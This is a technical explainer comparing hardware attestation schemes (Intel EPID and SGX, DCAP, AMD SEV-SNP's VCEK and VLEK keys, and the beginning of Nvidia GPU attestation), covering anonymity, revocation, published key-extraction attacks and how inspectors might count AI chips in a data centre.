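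Members whose hardware is still intact can use a method that takes less computation. For example, a driving licence with an EPID chip might expire, or its holder might lose the right to drive. Brickell and Li observe that an intact chip can compare its own secret with the list, using at most one exponentiation per entry, and sign a statement that it found no match. A verifier can believe this statement because an intact chip would not sign a false one. The more computationally intensive proof is needed only when there is suspicion that somebody has broken the chip.

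Researchers are still working to reduce the overhead of the list, particularly in versions meant to withstand quantum computers. In the scheme that Jeudy and Sanders presented in 2026, a signature takes about 170 kilobytes with 10 entries on the list and 5.3 megabytes with 1,000. They calculate that this is about 160 times more compact than the previous scheme of the same mathematical type.

### The security games

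Cryptographers often define security as a game between an attacker and a referee. In EPID's anonymity game, the attacker plays the issuer and creates the group's keys. It can make chips join the group, break chips open to read their secrets, and request signatures made against a revocation list of any earlier signatures it chooses. It then names two chips that it hasn't broken open, and the referee secretly picks one to sign a message. The scheme is anonymous if no feasible attacker can correctly guess the signer noticeably more than half the time.

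The rules forbid the attacker from breaking either of the two chips, because anyone who has a chip's secret can check whether that chip made any given signature. The attacker also may not put signatures from either chip on the list used in the test, or add the test signature to the list afterwards. A chip refuses to sign when one of its own signatures is on the list, so the refusal would identify it.

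In the unforgeability game, the referee plays the issuer. The attacker can enrol its own chips and extract secrets from others, but every key it obtains must end up revoked, either because the secret is on the first list or because one of the key's signatures is on the second. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature that it didn't request from a chip. If no feasible attacker can win, nobody can forge a membership or keep using a revoked one.

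Brickell and Li prove anonymity and unforgeability under assumptions about which calculations are infeasible. Anonymity depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, as does the unlinkability of DAA's tags. Unforgeability depends on the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is that an attacker given g1 raised to the powers γ, γ², γ³ and so on, together with g2^γ, cannot feasibly produce a number x along with g1^(1/(γ+x)). Forging a certificate without the issuer's secret would require a similar calculation. Both proofs also treat the hash function's outputs as perfectly random.

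Jeudy and Sanders identify a weakness in the original model, which relies on an honest revocation manager. The signature list contains only a base and a tag from each signature, so a chip can't check that the entries come from real signatures. A malicious verifier that wrote its own list could insert badly formed entries, and anyone trying to revoke an honest chip would need to forge only the base and tag. Brickell and Li had proposed that a manager who isn't fully trusted should publish the complete signature for each entry. Jeudy and Sanders reply that checking all these signatures every time a chip signs would hardly be acceptable, and they prove their own scheme secure against malicious lists.

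Ishida, Sakai and colleagues (2019), in *Proper Usage of the Group Signature Scheme in ISO/IEC 20008-2*, studied a standardised group signature scheme from which, they say, EPID is in practice derived. They found that the scheme keeps signers anonymous only if the issuer does not join the attack, and they supplied a simple patch. Their result doesn't contradict Brickell and Li's proof, which allows for a malicious issuer, because it concerns the parent scheme and not EPID itself. But it shows that a small difference between related schemes can determine whether users have to trust the issuer.

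### The argument against opening

Most group signature schemes make revocation much easier, because the manager can open a suspicious signature to identify the member who made it, then revoke that member. Brickell and Li considered this design and rejected it because the manager could open any signature at any time without the signer ever knowing.

With EPID, the manager can act against a signature only by adding it to a list that chips receive before they sign. Users can therefore discover whether somebody has revoked or is tracing their chip. If the chip is not on the list, they know that nobody can trace it, including the issuer and the manager.

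The words "or is tracing" matter because the list can be used to look for people as well as to exclude stolen keys. In the slides, Brickell and Li describe a government identity card that records a tag when the government issues it. If the holder later becomes a suspect, the government puts the tag on a watch list. The card then can't prove that it is absent from the list, so the official checking it knows that the holder is wanted. To prevent anyone else from doing this, the card accepts only lists that the revocation authority has signed.

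The promise that the user will know also depends on the card's design. The card can detect its own tag on a list, but according to the slides, the holder finds out only if the card reports it. A policy inside the card sets when it does so, perhaps within a maximum time, so a government that specifies the card could delay the warning. Still, EPID's watch list covers only signatures made after the listing, whereas a manager able to open signatures could also identify the signer of every old one.

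Brickell and Li accept that revocation without opening takes a lot of computation, but argue that it will rarely be needed. EPID authenticates devices rather than people, so a device that is stolen or gets a new owner is still genuine and needs no revocation. The issuer has to revoke a key only if somebody has extracted it, which Brickell and Li expect to require a separate physical attack on each device. A flaw that let attackers extract keys from many chips by software would undermine this argument, because the signature list could become very long.

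As in DAA, putting a chip's leaked secret on the revocation list exposes all the chip's past signatures. Brickell and Li say they included this as a deliberate penalty. They add that the issuer can't impose it on an honest user, because it never learns the secret of an intact chip. But someone who used the chip honestly before the secret leaked, perhaps a previous owner, loses their privacy too. Jeudy and Sanders also question how secrets would get onto the list in practice, since only the chip is supposed to know its secret.

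Some stolen keys will escape both lists. Brickell and Li (2009), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, concede that the issuer can probably never revoke an extracted key that the thief never uses, but note that such a key does no damage. A thief who uses the key without leaving evidence is harder to deal with. The investigators in the film example succeeded only because they could trace the content key in the ripping program to a particular signature.

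### Comparison with certificates, DAA and group signatures

Brickell and Li's slides compare EPID with the alternatives:

| | Ordinary certificates | DAA, random base | DAA, named base | EPID | Group signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can open a signature | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlinkable | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can check for a leaked private key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the scheme |
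| Can revoke whoever made a given signature | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Members can see their own revocation | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Only EPID has a "yes" in every row of the table, which EPID's designers made, and some of the answers need qualifying. DAA with a named base can revoke the maker of a signature only for verifiers that share the base name. The "no" for certificates in the last row seems harsh, since issuers commonly publish lists of revoked certificates, which an owner could check. EPID's "yes" for unlinkability depends on random bases, but the slides recommend a named base when a user registers for an account, because a thief with one extracted key could otherwise open many accounts at the same institution.

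The table also has no row for counting chips. In the data centre that declared 10,000 chips, EPID with random bases would show that each signer was genuine and not on either list, but one chip could still answer every challenge. An inspector could in principle count the chips by adding each new signature to the signature list before challenging the next chip, so that every signer had to prove it had not made any of the earlier signatures. For 10,000 chips, this would require about 50 million proofs, or nearly six days of computing at 10 milliseconds each, and the revocation authority would have to sign every new version of the list. A named base created for that one inspection would give the same count from 10,000 tags without these proofs.

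## EPID in Intel SGX, from launch to retirement

Intel used EPID for attestation in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a security feature it introduced with its Skylake processors. SGX lets a program set aside a protected region of memory, called an enclave, which the rest of the computer can't read or change. The processor encrypts the enclave's contents whenever they leave the chip, to keep out even the operating system and the machine's owner. A customer could therefore rent a computer from a cloud company and process secrets on it without trusting the company. Before sending any secrets, the customer would need evidence that the right program is running in an enclave on a real Intel processor, and not in software that imitates one. SGX identifies the program by its measurement, a hash of the enclave's initial code and data, and EPID provided the signature.

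Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) explains why the company chose an anonymous scheme. While designing SGX, Intel noticed a lack of services that let people use TPMs for general-purpose attestation. It set up its own free service and based it on EPID to protect users' privacy.

### How a processor obtained its key

According to *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* (Swami, 2017), each SGX processor leaves the factory with two secret keys. Intel keeps a copy of one, the root provisioning key, and later uses it to recognise the processor. Intel says it does not keep a copy of the other, the root seal key, from which the processor derives keys for encrypting its own stored data.

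The processor obtained its EPID key later, over the internet, using enclaves that Intel had written and signed. Chen, Zhang and Lai (2019), in *OPERA*, describe the same procedure as Swami:

1. The processor computed its Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a permanent identifier derived from the root provisioning key. It encrypted the PPID for Intel and sent it with the version numbers of its security-critical components.
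2. Intel recognised the processor and assigned it to an EPID group for processors of the same type and version. It sent back the group public key.
3. The processor picked its secret f at random and prepared a joining message that masked f. It signed a hash covering this message with another key derived from the root provisioning key, which proved that the message came from a real processor.
4. Intel checked the signature and returned a certificate on f. The processor encrypted f and the certificate and stored them on disk.

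The processor also sent Intel an encrypted copy of f, so that it could recover the key if somebody wiped the disk.

The PPID did the same job as a TPM's endorsement key. It was also a permanent serial number, like the Pentium III's, but Intel restricted access to it. An Intel program called the launch enclave controlled which enclaves could run, and it let only those signed by Intel use the provisioning key. Intel's 2018 update lists preventing abuse of the PPID as one of the launch enclave's purposes.

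### How Intel checked each signature

The relying party was usually the company that wrote the enclave program, and the company had to register with Intel as a service provider. When the company asked for evidence, its enclave passed a report to the quoting enclave, an Intel program with access to the EPID key. The report could carry 64 bytes of the company's own data, such as the hash of a public key for sending secrets to the enclave. The quoting enclave put these bytes into a quote with the program's measurement and its signer's identity, then signed the quote with the EPID key.

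After signing a quote, the quoting enclave encrypted the signature with an Intel public key. The service provider couldn't check the signature itself, so it forwarded the quote to Intel's attestation service. Intel decrypted the signature, checked it and returned a signed verdict.

This made attestation slower. On a test laptop, Chen and colleagues measured about 8 milliseconds to produce a quote and 195 milliseconds to send it to Intel and receive the verdict. Checking a basic EPID signature locally took only 14 milliseconds. (All the revocation lists were empty in these tests.)

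Intel also saw in each request which service provider was asking, which program was running, who had signed the program, and the 64 bytes of data. It was not supposed to learn which processor had signed the quote. The quote identified only the processor's group, which contained a million processors according to Intel's registration page and millions according to other Intel documentation cited by Chen and colleagues.

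### Swami's objections

Swami examined the Intel enclaves that handled joining and signing and found them secure, but concluded that the system was less anonymous than Intel claimed. One complaint was that a processor had to reveal its PPID to Intel when it joined, which "essentially destroys the anonymity of the platform" at that stage.

A DAA issuer also identifies each chip when it joins, but the chip's later signatures are still anonymous. Swami argues that Intel could have designed an anonymous joining protocol instead. Intel would then have needed another way to stop one processor from obtaining many memberships.

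Swami's other complaint was that only Intel could decrypt and verify signatures, which Swami also thought destroyed the signer's anonymity. The encryption alone doesn't destroy anonymity, because any member of the group could have made the signature that Intel decrypts, and Brickell and Li's proof of anonymity allows for an issuer that also verifies signatures.

However, the encryption forced everyone to rely on Intel to report whether a signature was valid. Swami points out that Intel could lie about this, by choice or under compulsion, and so help an impostor sit between a customer and an enclave. Chen and colleagues accept that customers already trusted Intel to build the processor and certify only real ones, but they distinguish this from trusting an internet service that outside attackers or rogue employees could compromise.

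EPID itself doesn't require such a service. In Chen and colleagues' prototype, OPERA, a publicly inspectable enclave is the issuer for a separate EPID group. Intel's service certifies this enclave periodically, perhaps once a day, and relying parties check each signature themselves in about 14 milliseconds.

A more worrying possibility is that Intel could decrypt the copy of f that each processor sent it. The processor encrypted this copy with a key derived from both of its factory keys. If Intel knew the root seal key as well as the root provisioning key, it could recover f and test it against the tag on any signature. Swami notes that outsiders can't tell whether the processor generates the root seal key internally or whether factory equipment creates it, installs it and then erases it. Swami argues that one should assume Intel knows the key unless the processor generates it internally.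 This isn't evidence that Intel kept any seal keys, but the anonymity of SGX depended on how the factory handled them, which users couldn't check.

### A shared prefix does not link two signatures

In a footnote, Swami makes the stronger claim that SGX always set the first 128 bits of the base to the service provider's ID, so, "contrary to what Intel claims", a platform's signatures were never unlinkable.

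This doesn't follow, because two bases can begin alike and still be different bases. Suppose that the provider's ID is 581 and that the processor adds random digits to it, giving the names 581-20 and 581-77. Suppose that these names hash to the bases 3 and 13. With the toy prime 23, two chips would produce these tags:

| | Name 581-20, base 3 | Name 581-77, base 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with f = 4 | 12 | 18 |
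| Chip with f = 7 | 2 | 9 |

Someone who sees the tags 12 and 18 knows that both signatures were meant for provider 581. To find out whether one chip made both, they would have to solve the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, as with any two random bases. The same is true if the ID is at the start of the base itself rather than at the start of a name that is hashed, since nobody knows how to use the bases' matching leading digits to find a relation between the tags.

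Swami would be right if the rest of the base also stayed the same, which depended on the signature mode. When a provider registered, Intel made it choose permanently between random-base and name-based signatures. In the random mode, according to Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Basenames*, the signer picks a new base name for every signature. If SGX randomised everything after the provider's ID, its random-base signatures were unlinkable in the usual sense. As Swami also observes, the ID did let Intel count how often each provider used attestation, but this is information about the provider, not the chip.

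An inspector could have registered as a provider in the name-based mode and counted the tags from a data centre. It would have needed Intel's help to compare the tags, because only Intel could decrypt the signatures. Security updates would have complicated the count, because a processor with updated components belonged in a different EPID group and would presumably have joined again with a new f and shown a new tag.

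### CacheQuote and Foreshadow

In 2018, two studies showed that Intel's implementation didn't protect the EPID key as well as the scheme required. In *CacheQuote*, Dall, De Micheli and colleagues recovered part of the long-term key from the quoting enclave of a laptop with a Skylake processor. A malicious attestation provider could use that part to link the machine's signatures to each other, which EPID was supposed to prevent even if the provider was also the issuer.

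Their example was a service from the messaging company Signal that tells users which of their contacts are on Signal without revealing their contact lists to the operators. The service runs in an enclave, and unlinkable signatures should prevent the attestation provider from learning which servers are running it. With the recovered key, the provider could link all the attestation requests from one of those servers.

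The attack required control of the machine's operating system, which SGX is designed to withstand. The attacker also had to read the EPID signatures, which only Intel could decrypt. Dall and colleagues had to modify the quoting enclave to use their own encryption key for the demonstration. They noted that in practice only Intel could carry out the attack, so the encryption that Swami criticised protected users from other attackers.

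Foreshadow, which researchers published in August 2018, was much more damaging. It let an attacker read the entire contents of an enclave, even if the program inside had no flaws. The researchers used it to extract a machine's complete attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that they used this key to sign false quotes for programs they controlled outside SGX, and that Intel's attestation service accepted the quotes.

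An attacker with such a key could pose as an enclave and collect the secrets customers sent to it, or invent the results of a computation and present them as a genuine enclave's. Intel confirmed that Foreshadow affected all its Core processors with SGX, according to the researchers' website. Two teams had found the flaw independently and reported it to Intel within three weeks of each other in January 2018, so it is quite possible that someone else had found it and not reported it.

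### Did unlinkability make the theft worse?

Van Bulck and colleagues argue that the privacy of SGX attestation made Foreshadow more dangerous. Because a relying party couldn't tell which key had made a signature, a thief could load one stolen key into any number of fake machines, and relying parties couldn't distinguish them from real ones until Intel revoked the key. One compromised machine was therefore enough to undermine trust in all SGX machines. The abstract of the original *Foreshadow* paper (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of affected devices in the millions.

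The owner of the declared data centre could have used this trick. With a key extracted from one real processor, the owner could have run 10,000 software imitations, each giving a valid answer to its own challenge.

Intel can use EPID's revocation lists to block a stolen key even if it has only a signature from one of the fake machines. All 10,000 fakes share that key, so discovering one could let Intel block them all with a single entry.

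But somebody has to discover the misuse first, as the investigators did in Brickell and Li's film example. With SGX, the evidence might be a secret that a customer sent only to the supposed enclave and later found for sale. Every quote passed through Intel's service, but Intel couldn't tell from quotes with random bases whether one key was signing for thousands of machines.

Foreshadow also undermined Brickell and Li's expectation that revocation would rarely be needed. The attack ran in software on ordinary processors, so an attacker whose stolen key was revoked could extract another.

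Intel had a better remedy for a flaw that affected a whole generation of processors. A processor's EPID group depended on the version of its security-critical components, so a repaired processor belonged in a new group, and the attestation service could treat signatures from the old group as out of date. Anjuna, which sells SGX software, told its users that it would help them move their data to new enclave versions and obtain new attestation keys. This approach deals with stolen keys without anyone having to find them, but every honest owner has to install an update before relying parties will trust the machine again.

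The argument from Foreshadow is therefore strong for random-base signatures but weaker for named-base ones. With a named base, the inspector would see the same tag from all 10,000 imitations and count them as one chip, without learning which chip the key came from.

### DCAP and the certificate for each platform

In December 2018, Intel announced an alternative called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which gives each machine its own certificate. Intel said large enterprises and service providers had consistently asked to build their own attestation services.

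Intel's *Orientation Guide* for DCAP gives four reasons for it. Some customers run much of their network where machines can't reach an internet service at runtime. Some don't want to let an outside company make decisions about trust. Some applications spread their work across many machines and would work better without a single point of verification. Finally, some environments have requirements that "conflict with the privacy properties that EPID provides".

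The guide doesn't give an example of such a conflict, but a likely example is a data centre that admits only its own machines to its network. An EPID signature could come from any of a million processors, so it can't show that a machine belongs to the data centre.

DCAP attestation uses a chain of ordinary signatures:

1. The processor derives a provisioning certification key from a secret in its hardware. Intel issues a certificate for the public half.
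2. A quoting enclave on the machine generates a second key pair, the attestation key. Another Intel enclave signs the public half of it with the provisioning certification key.
3. The quoting enclave signs quotes with the attestation key, using ECDSA, a standard signature scheme on elliptic curves.
4. The verifier checks the quote's signature, then the signature on the attestation key, then the machine's certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that belongs to Intel.

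Anyone who has the certificates can perform these checks. The operator downloads them from Intel when it installs the machines and keeps them in a local cache, together with revocation lists and information about which component versions are up to date. Verifiers can then use the cache instead of contacting Intel each time, although Chen and colleagues point out that they still depend on Intel for fresh revocation lists.

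The certificate is not anonymous, because the format that Intel (2020) specifies requires it to include the PPID, the identifier that the EPID system revealed only to Intel. It also contains a code for the processor's family and model and the version numbers of its security-critical components.

PPIDs are more reliable than keys for counting machines. A machine's provisioning certification key depends on its component versions, so an update can change the key and its certificate but not the PPID. The number of PPIDs may still differ from the number of processors, because Intel defines a PPID as identifying either a single processor package or a "platform instance", and one platform can contain several packages. For platforms with several packages, Intel's registration service stores the platform's root keys and uses them to derive the public keys it certifies. SGX is a feature of general-purpose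 processors, so a count of PPIDs also wouldn't show how many AI chips are attached to them.

DCAP requires Flexible Launch Control, which lets a machine's owner, instead of Intel, decide which enclaves may run and which of them may read the PPID. This suits a company that runs its own servers, but it gives less protection to someone using a machine they don't own.

Chen and colleagues describe the resulting problem for public clouds. Customers who can see the certificates can tell which physical machine is running their program. An attacker could use this to place a program on the same machine as a victim's and try to spy on it. If the cloud company hides the certificates and does the checking itself, customers have to trust the result, and a dishonest company could approve machines that don't have SGX. AMD, Intel's main competitor in server processors, lets cloud companies use a shared key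 instead of a key for each chip.

### What a stolen key can do under each scheme

DCAP doesn't make a key any harder to extract, but it changes what a thief can do with one:

| | EPID, random base | EPID, named base | DCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 10,000 fake machines with one stolen key look like | 10,000 unrelated signers | One signer, to each provider | One machine, to everyone |
| Who can notice the reuse | Nobody, from the signatures alone | A provider that compares the tags it receives | Anyone who compares certificates |
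| What the issuer needs for revocation | The secret, or a signature known to be forged | The secret, or a signature known to be forged | The machine's certificate |
| Extra work for honest chips | A proof for each listed signature | A proof for each listed signature | None |

To fake 10,000 machines under DCAP, the data centre's owner would have to obtain 10,000 real machines and extract a different key from each, which an attack like Foreshadow might make feasible. Every machine the inspector counted would still exist somewhere, but it might be an old machine in a warehouse and not one in the declared building.

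This protection only works if someone compares certificates. If a thief uses one stolen key against 10,000 cloud customers, each customer sees one valid certificate and has no reason to be suspicious. An inspector who sent all 10,000 challenges would notice the repetition immediately. Customers who shared their records would notice it too, but they would give up some privacy.

### The end of the EPID service

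Intel planned to restrict the developer version of its EPID attestation service after 29 September 2024, and it discontinued the whole service on 2 April 2025. Users could move to DCAP or to Intel Trust Authority, an attestation service that Intel runs.

Intel gave commercial reasons for the closure. Many of the products that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing lifetimes, newer products supported only DCAP, and Intel wanted to concentrate on the newer ones. It didn't mention Foreshadow, revocation or any difficulty with anonymous signatures, so the closure is weak evidence that anonymous attestation failed on its merits. The closure does show that Intel, which invented EPID and built it into its own processors, no longer thought EPID worth maintaining for SGX once the newer products were aimed at customers who wanted something else.

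The quoting enclave encrypted every signature for Intel, so nobody else could take over checking them. An old processor may still have a working EPID key, but a relying party can't verify its SGX quotes without Intel's service. If the signatures had been readable, as in OPERA, anyone with the group public keys could have kept checking them. SGX now supports remote attestation only through DCAP, which uses ECDSA signatures.

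### Lists of known machines

Keys could still be stolen after the switch to identifying certificates. In late 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from newer servers too. A stolen DCAP key comes with a genuine Intel certificate, so until Intel revokes that certificate, a customer who checks only the chain of signatures will accept a fake machine.

If someone keeps a list of known machines, such as the Proof of Cloud registry, a customer can also check whether a machine's PPID, or a similar permanent identifier, is on it. A thief might buy a used server, extract its key at home and pose as a cloud company. The certificate would be valid, but its PPID wouldn't be on the list, so the customer would refuse to send data. EPID's random-base signatures would make this check impossible, because the customer would have no permanent identifier to look up.

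Parts of such a list exist already. Intel issues the certificates and can recognise each machine, but a certificate doesn't include the machine's owner or location. A data centre operator that uses DCAP's caching service has the certificates for all its own machines and knows where they are. To be useful to a customer, a list has to combine both sets of information and give each machine's identifier, operator and location, along with who confirmed these facts and when.

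An earlier system, VC3, achieved something similar without a public list. As Chen and colleagues describe it, each cloud machine carried an additional quoting enclave for the cloud company, which added a second signature to show that the machine was in the company's possession as well as genuine. A customer could confirm that a machine belonged to the right company without learning the machine's PPID.

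A list or a second signature helps against thieves who don't have access to the listed machines, but not if the operator of a listed machine extracts the key, because the PPID will still match. A cloud customer may trust a well-known company not to do this. An inspector can't assume the same of a data centre's owner, who is the party under inspection, and would need someone else to confirm that the listed machines are where the owner says they are and haven't been tampered with.

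## AMD server chips, which carry both a chip key and a shared key

AMD's server processors can sign an attestation report with either a key unique to the chip or a key shared by many chips belonging to one cloud company. The reports are part of SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization-Secure Nested Paging), a feature of the EPYC processors that AMD has shipped since early 2021. Unlike SGX, SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. It protects the virtual machine even from the hypervisor, the cloud company's software that runs many virtual machines on one physical machine.

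As *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes, a small security processor inside the chip writes and signs an attestation report when a virtual machine requests one. The report contains a hash of the virtual machine's initial code and data, the firmware versions, and 64 bytes that the customer chooses, which can hold a nonce. It also has a field for the chip's identifier.

### The chip key

AMD calls the chip-unique key the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK. The chip derives it from its own secrets and the version numbers of its security-critical firmware, so a firmware update produces a new key. A relying party can therefore tell that a particular firmware version signed the report, not an older one with known flaws.

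AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a web service that creates the chip key's certificate for anyone who supplies a chip identifier and a set of version numbers. The certificate includes the identifier, which is 64 bytes long on older EPYC chips and 8 bytes on the generation code-named Turin. As with Intel's PPID, the identifier stays the same when an update changes the key, so an inspector should count identifiers rather than keys.

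### The shared key

In November 2022, AMD added an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, or VLEK. AMD keeps a secret 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud company and processor product. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), a chip obtains its VLEK like this:

1. The cloud company sends AMD the chip's identifier and firmware version.
2. AMD computes the key material for that version from the company's seed.
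3. AMD encrypts the result with a key derived from a secret of that one chip.
4. The hypervisor passes the encrypted package to the chip, which decrypts it and keeps it in internal memory.

The chip's identifier affects only how the shared key is delivered. Two chips of the same product and version receive the same key in different packages, and the cloud company never sees the key. If a company had 10,000 chips of one product, 6,000 on one firmware version and 4,000 on another, the chips would sign with two shared keys in total.

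AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) lists the contents of the shared key's certificate, which differ from the chip key's in only a few places:

| | VCEK certificate | VLEK certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Zero | Zero |
| Subject name | SEV-VCEK | SEV-VLEK |
| Processor product | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware version numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Chip identifier | Yes | No |
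| Cloud company identifier | No | Yes |

The shared key's certificate hides the chip's identity because it contains no chip identifier and many chips share its public key. The zero serial number doesn't hide the chip, since the chip key's certificate (VCEK) has one too. The IETF's draft profile for describing these reports, *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), accordingly classes the company identifier as the name of a group.

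The company identifier is useful to customers because a VCEK certificate, like Intel's DCAP certificates, doesn't show who has the chip. A VLEK certificate ties the signature to a named company, much as VC3's second signature did, without a public list of machines. But the customer has to trust the company to request the key only for chips in its own data centres.

### Who decides what the customer sees

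The cloud company decides, because it runs the hypervisor. AMD gives the hypervisor three relevant settings:

- A machine-wide setting fills the chip identifier field with zeroes in every report.
- A setting for each virtual machine, fixed at launch, bars it from using the VCEK.
- Another machine-wide setting leaves reports unsigned, which makes them useless as evidence to a distant party.

If the hypervisor has loaded a VLEK and hasn't barred the VCEK, the customer can request either signature. The default is then the VLEK.

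Blanking the identifier field does not hide the chip if it can still sign reports with its VCEK. Anyone can compute a few candidate public keys from an ECDSA signature and the signed message, and one of them is the signer's. Two reports signed with the VCEK by the same chip on the same firmware version would share a candidate key, so a customer could recognise the chip without knowing its identifier.

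A virtual machine can also request a secret key from the firmware, such as one for encrypting stored data. The firmware computes this key from the VCEK and some details of the virtual machine. A customer could therefore start identical virtual machines repeatedly and compare their keys to learn when two had run on the same chip. A company that wants to hide its chips must block use of the VCEK as well as blank the field. The VLEK can replace the VCEK both for signing attestation reports and for deriving these keys.

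Cloud providers differ in which key they use. enclaive's *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement* compared real reports and found that Microsoft's Azure and Google's cloud sign with the VCEK and show the chip identifier, while Amazon's AWS signs with the VLEK and blanks the identifier. *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* (Suzaki, 2026) lists the same keys for these three and adds that a fourth provider, Sakura, uses the VCEK.

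AWS uses both keys. *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* assigns the VLEK to shared machines and the VCEK to Dedicated Hosts, which are physical servers rented whole by one customer. It lists the same types of virtual machine for both. AWS doesn't give a reason there, but the chip identifier reveals less on a Dedicated Host, because the customer already knows that its virtual machines are on one server and there are no other customers on it to spy on.

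### What chip identifiers reveal about a fleet

A customer who can see chip identifiers can estimate how many machines a cloud company has. Suppose a rival company rents virtual machines on 200 different physical machines one day and records their identifiers. The next day it rents on 200 machines again, and 10 of the identifiers match those from the day before.

Ten is 5% of the second day's machines. If those machines are a fair sample, the first day's 200 make up about 5% of the whole fleet, so the fleet has about 200 × 200 / 10 = 4,000 machines. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

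The estimate assumes that the cloud company assigns machines at random each day, with every machine equally likely, and that the fleet stays the same overnight. Real clouds may not work like this. If returning customers tended to get their old machines back, the rival might find 40 matches and conclude that the fleet had only 1,000 machines.

Chance also affects the estimate, even with random assignment. A fleet of 4,000 would produce between 7 and 13 matches about three times in four, giving estimates from 5,700 down to 3,100. Larger samples of 1,000 machines on each day would produce about 250 matches on average, and the estimate would fall within about 5% of the truth roughly two times in three. The rival could follow the company's growth by repeating the exercise every few months.

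An inspector posing as an ordinary customer could use the same method to check a declared total. But the method would cover only the machines that the company offers for rent, and a company that wanted to hide machines would not rent them out.

The identifiers also make it easier to find a particular victim, a problem Chen and colleagues raised about Intel's certificates. A service that shows users its attestation report to earn their trust also shows them which chip it is running on. An attacker could keep renting and discarding virtual machines until one reported the same identifier.

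If the rival's chips signed with the VLEK and left the chip ID field blank, its 400 reports would contain no chip identifiers for the attacker to match.

### A shared key compared with a group signature

Group signatures such as EPID also hide a chip among others, but the VLEK is much simpler. The chip makes one ordinary ECDSA signature, without zero-knowledge proofs, and the computation doesn't grow with the length of a revocation list. Relying parties can check the certificates with OpenSSL, a standard tool, as AWS describes in *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*.

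The VLEK's anonymity also doesn't depend on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, because signatures made with the same key don't reveal which chip made them, however much computing power an attacker has. But few chips may share a given VLEK. An EPID group contained at least a million processors, whereas a VLEK covers one company's chips of one product and firmware version. If the company updated a single machine before the rest, that machine would have a key to itself until the others were updated.

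The VLEK has mostly the same drawbacks as any shared key. A thief who extracts it from one chip can sign as any of the company's chips with the same product and version. Relying parties that reject the stolen key also reject every legitimate machine that uses it, whereas EPID's lists would block only the key taken from that one chip.

AMD's certificates make revocation harder still. AMD's list of revoked certificates uses the internet's standard format, which identifies each one by its issuer and serial number. Every VLEK certificate has the serial number zero, so an entry for one would match every VLEK certificate from the same issuer. The list apparently can't single out one cloud company's key, let alone one chip. AMD could instead revoke the intermediate certificate that signs all VLEKs for a processor product, but this would also cut off companies whose keys had not been compromised.

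VCEK certificates have the same defect, but a relying party that distrusts one chip can refuse that chip's identifier. This isn't possible with the VLEK because it doesn't identify the chip.

The better remedy is probably a firmware update, as it was for SGX, because the new version number gives the company a new VLEK. AMD encrypts the new key separately for each chip, so it can withhold the key from a chip it knows somebody has broken open. In effect, this removes one member by starting a new group, so every honest machine has to load the new key.

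AMD also differs from a DAA or EPID issuer, which is not supposed to know a chip's secret. AMD holds the seeds, so it can compute any company's VLEK and sign with it. It can probably compute VCEKs too, because it issues certificates even for firmware versions it hasn't released, and no chip could have supplied the public keys for those. If an inspection relied on either key, both the inspector and the country under inspection would have to trust AMD not to forge reports.

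No one can count chips from VLEK signatures either, and the VLEK has no equivalent of EPID's named base, which would make counting possible. But AMD receives a chip identifier with each request for the key, so its records, if it keeps them, could show how many chips a company had enrolled. An inspector with access to those records could use them like a Privacy CA's records, although they would not show which chips were still running.

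### Both keys on one machine

AMD's server chips already support both identifying and anonymous attestation, and a provider can switch between them in software. The provider can block the chip's own key (the VCEK) for each virtual machine separately, so one virtual machine can use the VCEK while another on the same chip uses the provider's shared key (the VLEK). A provider could therefore give customers only the VLEK and reserve the VCEK for inspectors.

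Since October 2024, AMD's specification has let the hypervisor request a report on a running virtual machine without involving the customer. However, the firmware fills the report's 64 bytes of free data with zeroes, so an inspector can't insert a nonce and can't tell a fresh report from an old one. The hypervisor also can't get a report signed with the VCEK, the chip's own key, for a virtual machine that it has barred from using that key. To get a fresh VCEK signature, an inspector would need a separate virtual machine on the same chip, launched with that key allowed.

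Even that signature, like an SGX quote, would identify only the server's main processor, not the AI accelerators attached to it. AMD's newer Trusted I/O feature lets a virtual machine verify an accelerator, but the accelerator has to supply its own attestation.

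## Nvidia AI chips, which identify themselves one by one

Nvidia makes the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do much of the world's AI computing. Starting with the H100, announced in 2022, its data-centre GPUs can produce their own attestation, which each GPU signs with a key unique to that chip. A single signature therefore shows a verifier that the GPU is genuine and which GPU it is.

### From the factory to the result

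Nvidia builds a private key into each GPU at production and certifies the matching public key. A four-level chain of certificates leads from the GPU to Nvidia's root certificate. Nvidia also runs three online services for verifiers. One checks a GPU's evidence, one supplies the measurements that genuine firmware should produce, and one reports whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate.

An attestation goes like this:

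1. The customer's software sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware together with the nonce.
3. The verifier, which may be Nvidia's service or software that the customer runs, checks the signature and follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.
4. The verifier asks Nvidia's revocation service about the certificates. This request has its own nonce, so an attacker can't replay an answer from before a revocation.
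5. The verifier compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for those driver and firmware versions.
6. The verifier writes its findings into a result token, a short file that other programs can read.

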